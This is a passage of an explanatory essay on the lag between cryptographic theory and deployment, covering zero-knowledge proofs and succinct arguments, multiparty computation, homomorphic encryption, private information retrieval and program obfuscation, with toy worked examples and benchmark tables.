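In 2007 Yuval Ishai, Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky went back to the simple, enormous tables and noticed that the prover didn't have to write them down. Every entry is a weighted sum of values the prover already has, so the prover can compute the few entries it needs on request. They invented a way for the prover to commit to the rule that generates the table instead of the table itself.

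This approach has drawbacks. The questions are very long, so the verifier has to prepare them beforehand and spread that work over many runs of the same program. The commitment also needs a stronger hardness assumption than Kilian's hash function does. The prover's work still grows with the square of the computation's size because of the products, and a million recorded values means a trillion products.

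Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum took another route in 2008, when they published a paper on interactive proofs for "muggles", the Harry Potter books' word for people without magical powers. An honest prover in their protocol needs only polynomial time. The verifier asks a series of questions in which each answer restricts the next, until a dishonest prover has no consistent answer left. The protocol uses no cryptography, so it is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it suits only certain kinds of circuit. Later researchers made it fast for highly regular circuits. For some of these, Justin Thaler reduced the prover's work to between 10 and 100 times that of running the computation.

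In 2013, Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry, Bryan Parno and Mariana Raykova eliminated the quadratic growth in the prover's work. They encoded a circuit as a set of polynomials, chosen so that a correct record exists exactly when one polynomial divides another without remainder. The prover's work then grows only slightly faster than the computation. For a million values, it falls from about a trillion steps to something like tens of millions. Walfish called this a critical development in *A wishlist for verifiable computation*, a talk from about the time of the survey.

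Gennaro and colleagues also changed how the verifier asks its questions. Someone encrypts the questions once, and the prover answers them without being able to read them. The verifier can therefore reuse the questions indefinitely, and the prover can send its proof in a single message. Adding zero knowledge takes almost no extra work. In the same year, Parno, Gentry, Raykova and Jon Howell built the scheme into a system called Pinocchio, which includes a compiler for a subset of the language C.

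According to Walfish, this work cut the computation required by 20 orders of magnitude compared with a naive implementation of the theory. Most of this came from new mathematics, and systems researchers added parallel computation and better compilers. Faster computers can't account for the reduction, because it is measured against the theory's first constructions.

### What the systems could do in 2015

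Walfish and Blumberg's group reimplemented the main systems and ran them on the same hardware. In one test, multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices of 64-bit numbers, an ordinary program took 3.5 milliseconds, or 103 milliseconds with exact arithmetic. The third column of the table gives the number of runs after which preparing the questions and checking the results takes the verifier less total time than doing the exact calculation itself for every run.

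| System | Verifier's time per run | Runs needed to pay off | What it could handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler | 12 ms | 1 | very regular circuits |
| CMT | 36 ms | 1 | circuits with repeated parallel blocks |
| Pinocchio | 10 ms | thousands | most programs with fixed loop lengths |
| Zaatar | 26 ms | thousands | most programs with fixed loop lengths |
| Ginger | 14 ms | 980,000 | programs with repeated structure and little branching |
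| TinyRAM | 10 ms | 265 million | any C program, but only very short runs |

None of the systems beat 3.5 milliseconds, and Walfish and Blumberg admitted that published claims to beat local computation, including their own group's, relied on very slow baselines. TinyRAM was the most general system and needed the most setup, about nine months of processor time. Its figures are extrapolated because the system could not run a computation this large.

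The prover was worse off, usually doing several orders of magnitude more work than running the program required. Walfish and Blumberg suggested using the systems for spacecraft, whose owners might care far more about correctness than about overhead. In the talk, Walfish added that even the best systems could handle only about 10 million gates before running out of memory. Walfish warned that "implementation does not imply deployability" and wanted another thousandfold improvement.

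The survey called the systems "basically toys" and judged none of them practical enough for its inventors to raise venture capital. But Walfish and Blumberg expected real applications within a few years, and thought cloud computing might become a plausible use in about the same time. They considered an anonymous version of Bitcoin more speculative. In the more distant future, they imagined computers in which every component checks the others, so that a processor could detect errors in its graphics chip.

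### Private payments came first

The speculative application, private digital payments, was the one that succeeded. Bitcoin records payments on a public ledger, so anyone can check that nobody spends money they don't have, but anyone can also see the payments. In 2014 Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues published Zerocash, a design in which the payer attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the money exists, belongs to the payer and has not already been spent. The network checks the proof without being given the sender, the recipient or the amount. Zcash, a currency built on this design, launched in 2016.

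Payments suited the technology better than cloud computing did. Every private payment requires proving the same kind of statement, so one small circuit and one setup serve everybody. The payer creates one proof and a whole network checks it, so a slow prover is tolerable if the verifier is fast. Most importantly, the Zcash network cannot redo the calculation, as a cloud customer can, because it isn't allowed to see the data. The early theorists had wanted to save the verifier work, but the first product used their proofs mainly for privacy.

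The deployment lag in this case is 24 years, from the PCP theorem and Kilian's argument in 1992 to Zcash in 2016. Nobody published measurements from a working system until 2012. The lag is 31 years if counted from the 1985 paper, and only three if counted from the 2013 encoding by Gennaro and colleagues. That encoding was the result that Zcash could use, but nobody in 1992 could have known that it was missing.

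Zcash is still in use. Grigera Naón (2026), in *As Bitcoin stumbles, Zcash surges 27% as it accelerates a quantum-resistant upgrade*, reported a price of nearly $900 in December 2026. Users can choose whether to shield a payment from public view.

The deployed systems offered weaker guarantees than the original theorems in two ways. An interactive proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, whereas Zcash is safe only while certain problems remain hard. Pinocchio and similar systems also need a trusted setup. Whoever encrypts the questions starts from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can produce convincing proofs of false statements. In Zcash, that person could create money from nothing, and the fraud would be hard to notice because the amounts are hidden. The developers reduced the risk by splitting the secret among several people, so that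 a forger would have needed every share.

### Provers in 2025 and 2026

Investors have since changed their minds. The cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm a16z develops its own prover, Jolt, which accepts programs compiled for an ordinary type of processor. According to a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, the prover performs fewer than 800 finite-field multiplications for each processor cycle it proves. Engineers call such general-purpose systems zkVMs. These systems can do for longer programs what TinyRAM could do only for very short ones.

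Ron Rothblum, a researcher at the proof company Succinct, cites Thaler's 2025 estimate that the best zkVMs still do between ten thousand and a million times as much work as the computation itself. At that rate, proving one second of computing takes the same processor between three hours and twelve days. A cloud customer could hire two more providers and compare their answers for a tiny fraction of the price, so Walfish and Blumberg's prediction about the cloud has not come true. Proofs can be worth the extra work on blockchains, because one proof can spare thousands of computers from repeating the same calculation.

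Specialised provers are much faster. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) presents a system that proves large batches of hash computations. Hashing takes up most of the time in many applications of SNARKs, but older provers handle it badly because they work with very large numbers, while standard hash functions operate on individual bits. Flock represents the bits directly and proves many copies of one fixed circuit at once, which avoids much of the machinery that arbitrary programs require. Bünz, Rothblum and Wang optimised the code with help from AI coding agents.

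About six weeks later, *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) matched or exceeded Flock's peak speed. Srinath Setty had also led the work on Ginger and Zaatar, two of the slow systems in the 2015 comparison. Both new provers ran on Apple's M4 Max, a laptop processor.

| Hash function | Flock, one core | Flock's cost relative to plain hashing | BinarySpartan, twelve cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 82,100 per second | under 250 times | 872,000 per second |
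| SHA-256 | 42,100 per second | about 170 times | 401,000 per second |
| Keccak | 30,700 per second | about 245 times | 287,000 per second |

On SHA-256, Flock was more than 500 times faster than the fastest prover its designers tested that uses elliptic curves, which are also used in much of today's public-key cryptography. For this one kind of computation, provers have more or less achieved the thousandfold improvement Walfish wished for. The comparison with plain hashing somewhat favors Flock, though, because the baseline did not use the chip's dedicated hashing instructions.

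Flock's speed also depends on batch size. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with Flock, reports timings on a single server core. Flock took 90 milliseconds to prove 256 BLAKE3 steps, or fewer than 3,000 steps a second, and 19.8 seconds to prove about a million, or about 53,000 steps a second. Rothblum describes Flock as a research prototype and advises against using it in production.

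According to the benchmarks in *report q1*, a prover called Binius takes about five seconds to prove a SHA-256 hash on a phone, using at most 45 megabytes of memory. Researchers also use succinct arguments to prove which neural network produced an output.

Zero-knowledge proofs have also recently been used outside payments. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues, March 2026) estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 1,200 error-corrected qubits could break the elliptic curves that protect most cryptocurrencies. Publishing the quantum circuits for this attack might have helped attackers, so the team instead published a zero-knowledge proof that it had such circuits. Gidney, a member of the team, described this as a compromise that gave defenders what they needed for planning and kept the details from attackers.

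The proof certified that a simulator had run as written. The simulator checked that a secret circuit computed the right function and counted the circuit's operations. A month later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how security researchers attacked that simulator. A succinct argument can guarantee that a program ran as written, but if the program has a flaw, the proof can be valid even though the result is wrong.

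### Going back to weaker assumptions

BinarySpartan needs no trusted setup, and its security depends on a hash function, so it avoids two of the concessions that made the first deployment possible. Its proofs grow slowly with the size of the computation. In the talk, Walfish had been willing to accept longer proofs if the other overheads fell.

The change is timely because elliptic curves now look less safe. Guan and colleagues cite work that derives a subexponential algorithm for the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends, assuming that the AI-discovered refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis hold. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that officials did not say anyone had broken current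 encryption. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, went further and inferred that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

Neither discussed proof systems, but a prover that could break the elliptic curve that a succinct argument relies on could forge proofs. Zcash is one of the systems that have to replace their cryptography. In May 2026, one of its main developers promised to make it fully safe against quantum computers within 12 to 18 months. Grigera Naón reports that a separate group is designing a new pool for private payments.

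## Computing on data that stays hidden

A zero-knowledge proof hides data from the verifier, but the prover has to see all of it. That suits someone who wants to prove a fact about their own money, but not rival companies that want to compare their costs, or a hospital that wants to rent computing power without showing anyone its patients' records. Cryptographers have found two general solutions. In secure multiparty computation, several parties jointly compute a result from their private inputs and learn nothing beyond that result. In fully homomorphic encryption, a server computes on a customer's encrypted data without decrypting it and returns an encrypted answer. Theorists posed the two problems within a few years of each other, but they solved the first more than twenty years before the second.

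### From two millionaires to any computation

In 1979 the inventors of RSA asked how two people could play a fair game of poker only by exchanging messages, as Privacy Guides' *Multi-Party Computation Explained* (2025) recounts. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed a more general problem in 1982. In his *Protocols for Secure Computations*, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. A trusted friend could hear both figures and announce the answer, but Yao looked for a procedure that could replace the friend.

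In Yao's first solution, one millionaire sends the other a number for every level of wealth the other might have. They need ten numbers if they count in whole millions up to ten million, but a billion if they count in dollars up to a billion. Yao also proved that every function of two inputs has a protocol whose communication grows only in proportion to the size of a circuit for the function. For larger groups, the bound on communication multiplied together the number of inputs each person might have, so for ten people with a thousand possible inputs each, it would be at least $10^{30}$.

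Barak and colleagues credit the fully general result to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, who in 1987 gave an efficient protocol for any number of parties. They first assumed that everyone follows the instructions, though some may try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. Cryptographers call security under this assumption semi-honest security. The three then removed it by having each party prove in zero knowledge that its messages obey the protocol. In 1988 two other teams showed that hardness assumptions are unnecessary if most parties are honest.

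### A garbled AND gate

Yao's best-known method, the garbled circuit, dates from the same period. He presented it in talks but never formally published it, according to *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018).

Suppose Alice and Bob run two companies and want to know whether both favour a merger. This takes a single AND gate, whose output is 1 (yes) only if both inputs are 1. Alice picks two random numbers, called labels, for each input and for the output:

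- Alice's answer: 17 for no, 52 for yes
- Bob's answer: 38 for no, 71 for yes
- the result: 24 for no, 90 for yes

She then locks the correct result label under each pair of input labels. In this toy version she adds the three numbers and keeps the last two digits.

| Alice | Bob | Result | Locked entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 17 + 38 + 24 → 79 |
| no | yes | no | 17 + 71 + 24 → 12 |
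| yes | no | no | 52 + 38 + 24 → 14 |
| yes | yes | yes | 52 + 71 + 90 → 13 |

Alice shuffles the four locked entries and sends them to Bob, along with the label for her own answer. If she favours the merger, she sends 52. Bob learns nothing from this because he doesn't know what 52 stands for.

Bob also needs the label for his own answer, but asking Alice for it would reveal the answer. They use oblivious transfer, in which Bob receives one of two labels and Alice doesn't learn which. In one version, Bob sends two public keys, constructed so that he can know the private key for only one. Alice encrypts one label with each key, and Bob can decrypt only the label he chose.

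If Bob opposes the merger, he now holds 52 and 38. A random marker on each label tells him which entry to open, here 14. He subtracts 52 and 38, which gives −76, or 24 modulo 100, and Alice has told him that 24 means no. He has learned nothing about her answer, because his own "no" settled the result. If he had said yes, the result would have revealed her answer, and no protocol can prevent that. (Real systems lock the labels with a hash function or a cipher, since plain addition leaks information.)

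In a larger circuit, Alice keeps the meaning of the intermediate labels secret. The label Bob gets from one gate is a key to the next, so he can run a whole program without learning any of its intermediate values.

### Fairplay and faster garbling

*Fairplay* (Malkhi, Nisan and colleagues, 2004) presented the first notable general-purpose system, 22 years after Yao's paper. The system compiles programs into garbled circuits, which grow large for the same reasons as the circuits behind succinct arguments. Even looking up one item in a list takes gates for every item, because the position may be secret.

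Malkhi and colleagues tested the system on two ordinary PCs. Comparing two 32-bit numbers took 1.25 seconds over a fast local network and 4.01 seconds over a slow connection. Finding the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers used 4,383 gates and took 7.09 seconds on the fast network, or a little over 600 gates a second.

Fairplay gave only weak protection against a dishonest garbler, who could send a circuit that computes something other than the agreed function. The garbler prepares $m$ circuits, the other player picks one to use, and the garbler has to open the rest for inspection. A dishonest garbler escapes detection with probability $1/m$, which was one half in the timed tests because they used two circuits.

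Evans and colleagues reported that by 2018, two-party systems could process about 3 million gates a second if both parties followed the protocol. Systems that also withstand cheating improved far more, from about 0.13 gates a second in the first substantial attempt, in 2008, to more than 800,000 in a 2017 system. Faster networks explain part of this gain, since the 2017 test used a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

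Much of the rest came from new mathematics. Researchers found a way to evaluate XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ, without any encryption. They also cut the table for an AND gate from four entries to two. A 2015 proof showed that two was the minimum for methods of the kind then known. In 2021 Mike Rosulek, who co-wrote the book, and Lawrence Roy found a different kind of method that needs about one and a half.

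### The sugar beet auction

The first large practical use was in farming. Several thousand Danish farmers held contracts to supply sugar beet to Danisco, the country's only processor. When the European Union cut its support for the crop, the contracts needed to move to the farms where beet was still most profitable. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues built an auction for this, which they describe in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*. Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at every possible price, and the auction had to find the price at which supply met demand.

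Farmers feared that if Danisco ran the auction, it could learn from their bids how productive their farms were and use this when it renegotiated their contracts. Danisco would not leave the auction to the farmers' association, partly because some contracts secured debts that farmers owed the company. Hiring consultants would have been expensive. So Danisco, the association and the research team each ran one server, and the three servers together acted as the auctioneer.

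They used secret sharing instead of garbled circuits. Suppose a farmer wants to buy 40 tons at a certain price. The farmer's computer picks a random line that equals 40 at $x = 0$, such as $40 + 7x$, and gives the three servers its values at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 47, 54 and 61. Any two servers could reconstruct the line and find 40, but one server could not. (The real system works modulo a large prime, so a single value reveals nothing at all about the bid.) A second farmer wants 25 tons and uses the line $25 + 3x$, so the servers receive 28, 31 and 34. Each server adds its two numbers, and the sums, 75, 85 and 95, lie on the line $65 + 10x$. The servers now hold shares of the total demand, 65 tons, although none of them has received either bid.

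Addition therefore needs no communication, but multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages, and comparing two hidden numbers requires many multiplications. Bogetoft and colleagues designed a faster comparison method and an auction that needed very few comparisons. There were 4,000 possible prices, and each comparison of supply with demand ruled out half of the remaining prices, so about 12 comparisons were enough. By contrast, *FairplayMP*, a general-purpose successor to Fairplay, took about 8 seconds to run a different type of auction with only four bidders.

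The auction took place on 14 January 2008 on three laptops, with 1,229 bidders. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports some 2,400 bids, as each farmer could bid both to buy and to sell. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* gives the running time as about thirty minutes. Bogetoft and colleagues did not time the real auction, but they ran tests with random bids on the same machines. With many bidders, the servers spent most of their time on ordinary decryption of the incoming shares rather than on the secret comparisons. Rights to produce about 25,000 tons changed hands, and the organisers later ran the auction again.

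This was real use, 26 years after Yao's paper and 21 after the general theorem, but the security was weaker than the theorem allows. The system relied on the three operators to follow the protocol, and any two of them could have pooled their shares and read every bid. It also had no defence against a farmer who tampered with the bidding software. The team knew how to add one but judged the risk too small to justify the extra computation.

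Secrecy was also only part of the attraction. The farmers needed some kind of national exchange, and this one was cheap because a research project had built it. But about 80% of survey respondents said keeping their bids confidential was important. The design also spared two organisations with conflicting interests a long negotiation over who could hold the data and who would be liable for a leak.

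### Uses since the auction

Many later users also had data they could not legally or safely pool. In Estonia, 43% of the IT students who enrolled over a five-year period had failed to graduate, and an industry association wondered whether employers were luring them away. Privacy law prevented the tax and education authorities from combining their records. Three servers analysed the records in secret-shared form and found no link between working while studying and failing to graduate on time. In Boston, employers used a similar system to contribute salary data to a study of pay gaps without showing anyone their payrolls.

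Another use needs only one organisation, which avoids the difficulty of persuading rivals to cooperate. A company can split a secret key between two servers that log users in together without ever assembling the key, so an intruder has to break into both servers to steal it. In 2021 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought Unbound, which sold such systems. Firms that hold cryptocurrency for customers now commonly split their keys this way.

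Outside key protection, adoption has been slow. In *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces*, Fabianek, Krenn and colleagues (2024) described multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption as still entering their first commercial applications, although an international standard for multiparty computation already existed. They attributed much of the difficulty to the assumption that server operators will not collude. Faster protocols can't remove the need for users to find operators they believe will stay independent.

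### Homomorphic encryption and the problem of noise

Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one server, so there is no risk of servers colluding. Ron Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked in 1978 whether it was possible. They knew RSA already allowed part of it. In a toy version of RSA, the sender cubes a number and keeps the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, and 17 is the encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4. Anyone can multiply hidden numbers this way, but RSA offers no way to add them, and a general computer needs both operations.

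Neupane (2020), in *A brief history on Homomorphic learning*, describes the next three decades as a long silence with occasional partial results. One of these, a 2005 scheme, allowed any number of additions but only one multiplication.

The solution that finally worked uses encryption with small random errors, called noise. A simple scheme that Gentry and three colleagues published in 2010 shows why noise is a problem. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the sender takes a random multiple of 101, adds a small even number, and adds the bit. One encryption of 1 is $7 \times 101 + 6 + 1 = 714$, and another is $5 \times 101 + 8 + 1 = 514$. To decrypt, the key's owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd. The remainders are 7 and 9, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

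A server that doesn't know the key can still add and multiply the encrypted numbers:

| Operation | Encrypted result | Remainder | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 714 + 514 | 1,228 | 16 | 0 | 0 (as 1 + 1 is even) |
| 714 × 514 | 366,996 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| 366,996 × 514 | 188,635,944 | 62 | 0 | 1 |

The last line is wrong. The noise should have been $63 \times 9 = 567$, but that is larger than the key, so dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 62 and the bit flips. A larger key only postpones the failure, because multiplying two equally noisy numbers doubles the number of digits in the noise, which soon exceeds a key of any fixed size.

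### Bootstrapping

Decrypting a bit and encrypting it again would remove the accumulated noise, but a server that could do this could also read the data. In 2009, Gentry solved this problem by giving the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. The server uses it to run the decryption procedure as another computation on encrypted data. The output is a new encryption of the same bit, and its noise comes only from running that procedure, not from the old encryption. Cryptographers call this step bootstrapping.

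For example, suppose a scheme tolerates 60 digits of noise and a fresh encryption has 5. Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds their digits of noise, so successive rounds of multiplication give 10, 20 and 40 digits. Another round would give 80 and destroy the data. If running the decryption procedure produces 25 digits of noise, the server can bootstrap at 40 and get back down to 25. Multiplying two refreshed numbers gives 50, which is below 60, so the server can bootstrap again and repeat this forever.

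If the scheme tolerated only 45 digits, multiplying two refreshed numbers even once would exceed the limit. A scheme must therefore be able to run its own decryption procedure and still have room for one more operation. Gentry proved in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* that this is enough to make any computation possible. Gentry's own scheme at first fell just short of this requirement. Publishing a disguised hint about the secret key simplified its decryption but required an additional hardness assumption.

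### What bootstrapping costs

Measurements soon showed how impractical the first version was. In *Implementing Gentry's Fully-Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, Gentry and Halevi (2010) reported that one bootstrapping operation took 30 seconds at their "small" setting and 30 minutes at their "large" one, which is harder to break. The public key was 70 megabytes at the small setting and 2.3 gigabytes at the large one.

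Later systems were much faster, though they didn't all do the same job:

| System | Time for one bootstrapping | Data refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| Gentry and Halevi, 2010 | 30 seconds to 30 minutes | one bit |
| HElib, 2014 | about 6 minutes | thousands of bits |
| FHEW, 2014 | about half a second | one bit, with one logic operation included |
| TFHE, 2016 | under a tenth of a second | one bit, with one logic operation included |

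Ducas and Micciancio, who developed FHEW, compared its half-second refresh with HElib's six minutes. HElib took about 700 times as long, but it refreshed a long list of values at once. In one of its developers' tests, the list held 1,024 values of 16 bits each. At six minutes for the whole list, that is about 22 milliseconds per bit, so HElib was faster for anyone with enough data to fill the list. FHEW was better for someone who needed a single answer quickly. The systems also aimed at different levels of security, so even the per-bit comparison is rough.

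Improvement is clearer within a single line of work. TFHE reworked the mathematics of FHEW, which cut the bootstrapping time by roughly a factor of ten and shrank the bootstrapping key from about a gigabyte to 24 megabytes. But homomorphic encryption had been so slow that even this left it slower than multiparty computation. Fairplay's comparison of two 32-bit numbers used 190 gates, not counting the inputs, and took 1.25 seconds in 2004. With one bootstrapping per gate, the same comparison would take about four days at Gentry and Halevi's large setting, 95 seconds with FHEW and up to 19 seconds with TFHE. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best homomorphic systems were still thousands of times slower than multiparty computation in typical applications, although they needed less communication.

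Engineers have since turned to specialised chips. Most of the computing time in homomorphic encryption goes to arithmetic with very long polynomials, which ordinary processors handle poorly. In 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began paying several teams to design hardware for this work. Intel demonstrated its chip, Heracles, in February 2026. In the company's own tests, Heracles ran the basic operations of homomorphic encryption about 1,000 to 5,500 times as fast as a 24-core server processor. These are relative speeds for separate operations, so they can't be added to the series of bootstrapping times. But they suggest that hardware can now speed up homomorphic encryption as much as a decade of better algorithms did, at least for customers who can get the chip.

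### The first products avoid bootstrapping

In 2020 Neupane judged homomorphic encryption "far off" from efficient use by businesses. In January 2021 Microsoft used it in the Edge browser's Password Monitor, which warns people if their passwords have appeared in a leak. The browser encrypts each login and sends it to Microsoft's server, which compares it with a database of leaked logins without decrypting it and returns an answer that only the browser can read.

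Apple followed in 2024 with two features for the iPhone. One looks up who is calling without revealing the number to the company that runs the directory. The other identifies landmarks in photos. The phone condenses part of a photo into a list of numbers and encrypts the list, and Apple's server searches for the closest match in an index of landmarks.

The deployment lag is 12 years from Gentry's proof to Edge, or 43 years from the question posed in 1978. But neither company's system uses bootstrapping. Each performs a short computation that its engineers know in advance, so they can choose a key large enough for all the noise. The encryption schemes came out of the research that followed Gentry's breakthrough, but the products don't need to run programs of any length, which is the ability that made the proof a breakthrough.

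A stricter count would therefore end with a product that relies on bootstrapping. A good candidate is the TFHE-based network for confidential cryptocurrency payments that the French company Zama opened at the end of 2025. That would make the lag 16 years.

All these systems depend on the hardness of lattice problems, so the AI-discovered quantum algorithm would threaten them if anyone made it practical. Multiparty computation with an honest majority would be safe, because the 1988 protocols don't depend on any problem being hard.

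### Looking something up without revealing what

Apple's caller lookup also belongs to an older line of research, private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch an item from a database without showing its owner which one. Yao listed this among the uses of secure computation in 1982. In 1995 Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich, Eyal Kushilevitz and Madhu Sudan found a method that uses two servers with identical copies of the database. To fetch item 3, a user sends the first server a random list of items, and sends the second the same list with item 3 added, or removed if it was already there. Each server combines the items on its list with XOR and returns the result. When the user combines the two answers, everything except item 3 cancels, and each server has seen only a random list. A single-server version followed in 1997, based on a hardness assumption, but the server had to do slow arithmetic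 on every item for each query. Radu Sion and Bogdan Carbunar calculated in 2007 that sending the user the entire database was faster than using the schemes of the time. By 2011 Femi Olumofin and Ian Goldberg had found that newer schemes, including one based on lattices, could be much faster than a full download. The best single-server systems of 2023 could search about 10 gigabytes a second on one processor core, close to the speed at which the core can read its memory. Apple's feature arrived in 2024, 29 years after the two-server method and 17 years after Sion and Carbunar's result seemed to rule out practical use.

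### Language models are still too slow

The products that work all do one small, fixed task. A large language model does billions of multiplications for each token, or word fragment, and between them applies functions that are awkward to compute with additions and multiplications alone. Cachemir, a research system from early 2026, ran Llama-3-8B, an open model that is small by current standards, under homomorphic encryption on graphics processors. It took a little under 100 seconds per token, so a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens would take about 11 hours. Without encryption, a single graphics processor produces dozens of tokens a second from the same model. In 2023, multiparty computation with three servers took about five minutes per token on a similar model.

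Training takes far more computation than answering a question, so the proposal to train an AI entirely under encryption is even further from practical use. Companies that want to keep people's conversations with AI private mostly rely on secure hardware instead. Apple uses homomorphic encryption to recognise landmarks, but its servers decrypt requests to its larger language models and process them on chips designed to prevent even Apple's staff from seeing them. This adds little computing time. But users have to trust the manufacturer, and Evans and colleagues noted that researchers keep finding new attacks on such hardware.

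## Cryptographic results that stayed unused or later failed

Succinct arguments, multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption all eventually reached the public, but counting only the successes makes theory look more useful than it is. Program obfuscation has been a central goal of theoretical cryptography since 2001 and still has no real users. Electronic cash was practical to run on 1990s computers but still lost its users. Other tools were fast and well studied, but then somebody found that the problem they relied on wasn't hard. In 2026, AI systems began to find such weaknesses too.

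### Program obfuscation

An obfuscator scrambles a program without changing what it does. With a strong enough obfuscator, a company could give away a program containing a secret key without users being able to extract the key. Programmers already scramble code by renaming variables and adding junk instructions, but a patient expert can usually undo this.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues asked what guarantee an obfuscator could offer. The obvious one is that the scrambled code is no more useful than the same program locked in a box, where a user can only type inputs and read outputs. They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their counterexample is, roughly, a program that contains a password and a secret and accepts two kinds of input:

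- Given the password, it returns a certain code word.
- Given another program, it runs that program on the password, and reveals the secret if the answer is the code word.

Anyone who has the program's code, however well scrambled, can run the program with a copy of itself as the input. The program runs the copy on the password, the copy returns the code word, and the program then outputs the secret. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs would have to guess the password.

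The same paper proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It concerns two programs of equal length that give the same output on every input, such as one that computes $(x+1)^2$ and one that computes $x^2+2x+1$. The obfuscator scrambles one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and an attacker who knows both originals tries to tell which one was scrambled. The obfuscator is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing.

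This would be easy if running time didn't matter. The obfuscator could run the program on every input and publish the table of answers. Equivalent programs produce identical tables, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power could not tell which program had been obfuscated. But for a program with a 64-bit input, the table has about 18 billion billion entries. Cryptographers wanted an obfuscator that runs in polynomial time.

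The definition doesn't guarantee that anything in particular is hidden, so it also seemed too weak to be useful. In 2007 Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator that meets it hides as much as any other obfuscator can. Suppose another obfuscator could turn a program $P$ into a version $Q$ that hides a key. After padding to equal length, $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent programs, so nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. Scrambling $Q$ can't expose the key, since anyone who holds $Q$ could do the scrambling. Scrambled $P$ must therefore hide the key as well.

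In 2013 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters found a way to build other tools from this guarantee. One of their examples turns a function $F$, which needs a secret key and produces random-looking numbers, into public-key encryption:

1. The owner publishes a scrambled program that contains the key for $F$. Given a message and a random 128-bit seed, the program stretches the seed into a 256-bit string $t$ and outputs $t$ together with the message masked by $F(t)$.
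2. The owner, who knows the key, computes $F(t)$ and removes the mask.
3. To see why an eavesdropper learns nothing, imagine that $t$ were truly random instead of stretched from a seed. No efficient eavesdropper could notice the change. But only a tiny fraction of 256-bit strings come from a 128-bit seed, so the program would almost certainly never compute $F$ at this $t$.
4. The program would then behave identically if it contained a damaged key that works everywhere except at $t$. Scrambling makes the two programs indistinguishable, so the eavesdropper might as well have the damaged key, which is no help in removing the mask.

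Public-key encryption was already decades old, but the same technique soon produced many tools that nobody had known how to build.

### Candidates, attacks and a proof

Sahai and Waters also helped design the first candidate obfuscator in 2013, with Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Mariana Raykova. It translated a program into a long series of matrices whose product determined the output, disguised the matrices with random factors, and encoded them. The encoding let a user multiply the hidden matrices and test whether the result was zero, supposedly without learning anything else.

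The original obfuscation candidate relied on new hardness assumptions that were later broken. From 2015, cryptanalysts found that each successful zero test leaked a little more than a yes or no answer, and that combining several leaks could expose the hidden values. Designers repaired their schemes, and attackers broke many of the repairs. In 2017, Gentry and Halevi, who had helped design the original candidate, worked with Yilei Chen to break it for certain kinds of program.

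Early implementations of program obfuscation were as impractical as the first homomorphic encryption. In 2014 one team scrambled a program that only checked a 14-bit password, and the result took up 25 gigabytes. Daniel Bernstein and three colleagues recovered the password in 19 minutes on 21 PCs. There were only 16,384 possible passwords, and they had found a much faster way to run the program on all of them.

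In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai finally built an obfuscator from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes, which showed that obfuscation is feasible if those assumptions hold. Their construction still needs far too much computation to run in practice, partly because it uses a long chain of reductions in which one encryption procedure has to run inside another for each bit of the program's input.

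Scrambling is more practical for programs that do narrower tasks. A 2018 system scrambles programs that only check whether chosen bits of the input have chosen values. For 64-bit inputs, scrambling took 6.7 hours and each run took 2.4 seconds. For general programs, the most prominent recent attempt is Diamond iO, which Sora Suegami and colleagues proposed in 2025. It replaces the nested encryption with matrix multiplications, and its developers have released code, though only for very small circuits. But its security proof needs a new assumption, so the simpler design loses part of what the 2020 proof achieved.

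Nobody yet relies on general-purpose obfuscation, so it is a censored case, with a deployment lag of at least six years from the 2020 proof and at least 25 years from when Barak and colleagues posed the problem. The 2020 construction uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break, so part of its foundation may be obsolete before it becomes practical to use.

### Electronic cash

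Something other than cost stopped David Chaum's electronic cash. In 1982 he invented the blind signature, which lets a bank sign a digital coin without seeing it. In a toy version of RSA that uses remainders after division by 33, the bank signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it. Only the bank is supposed to know how to sign.

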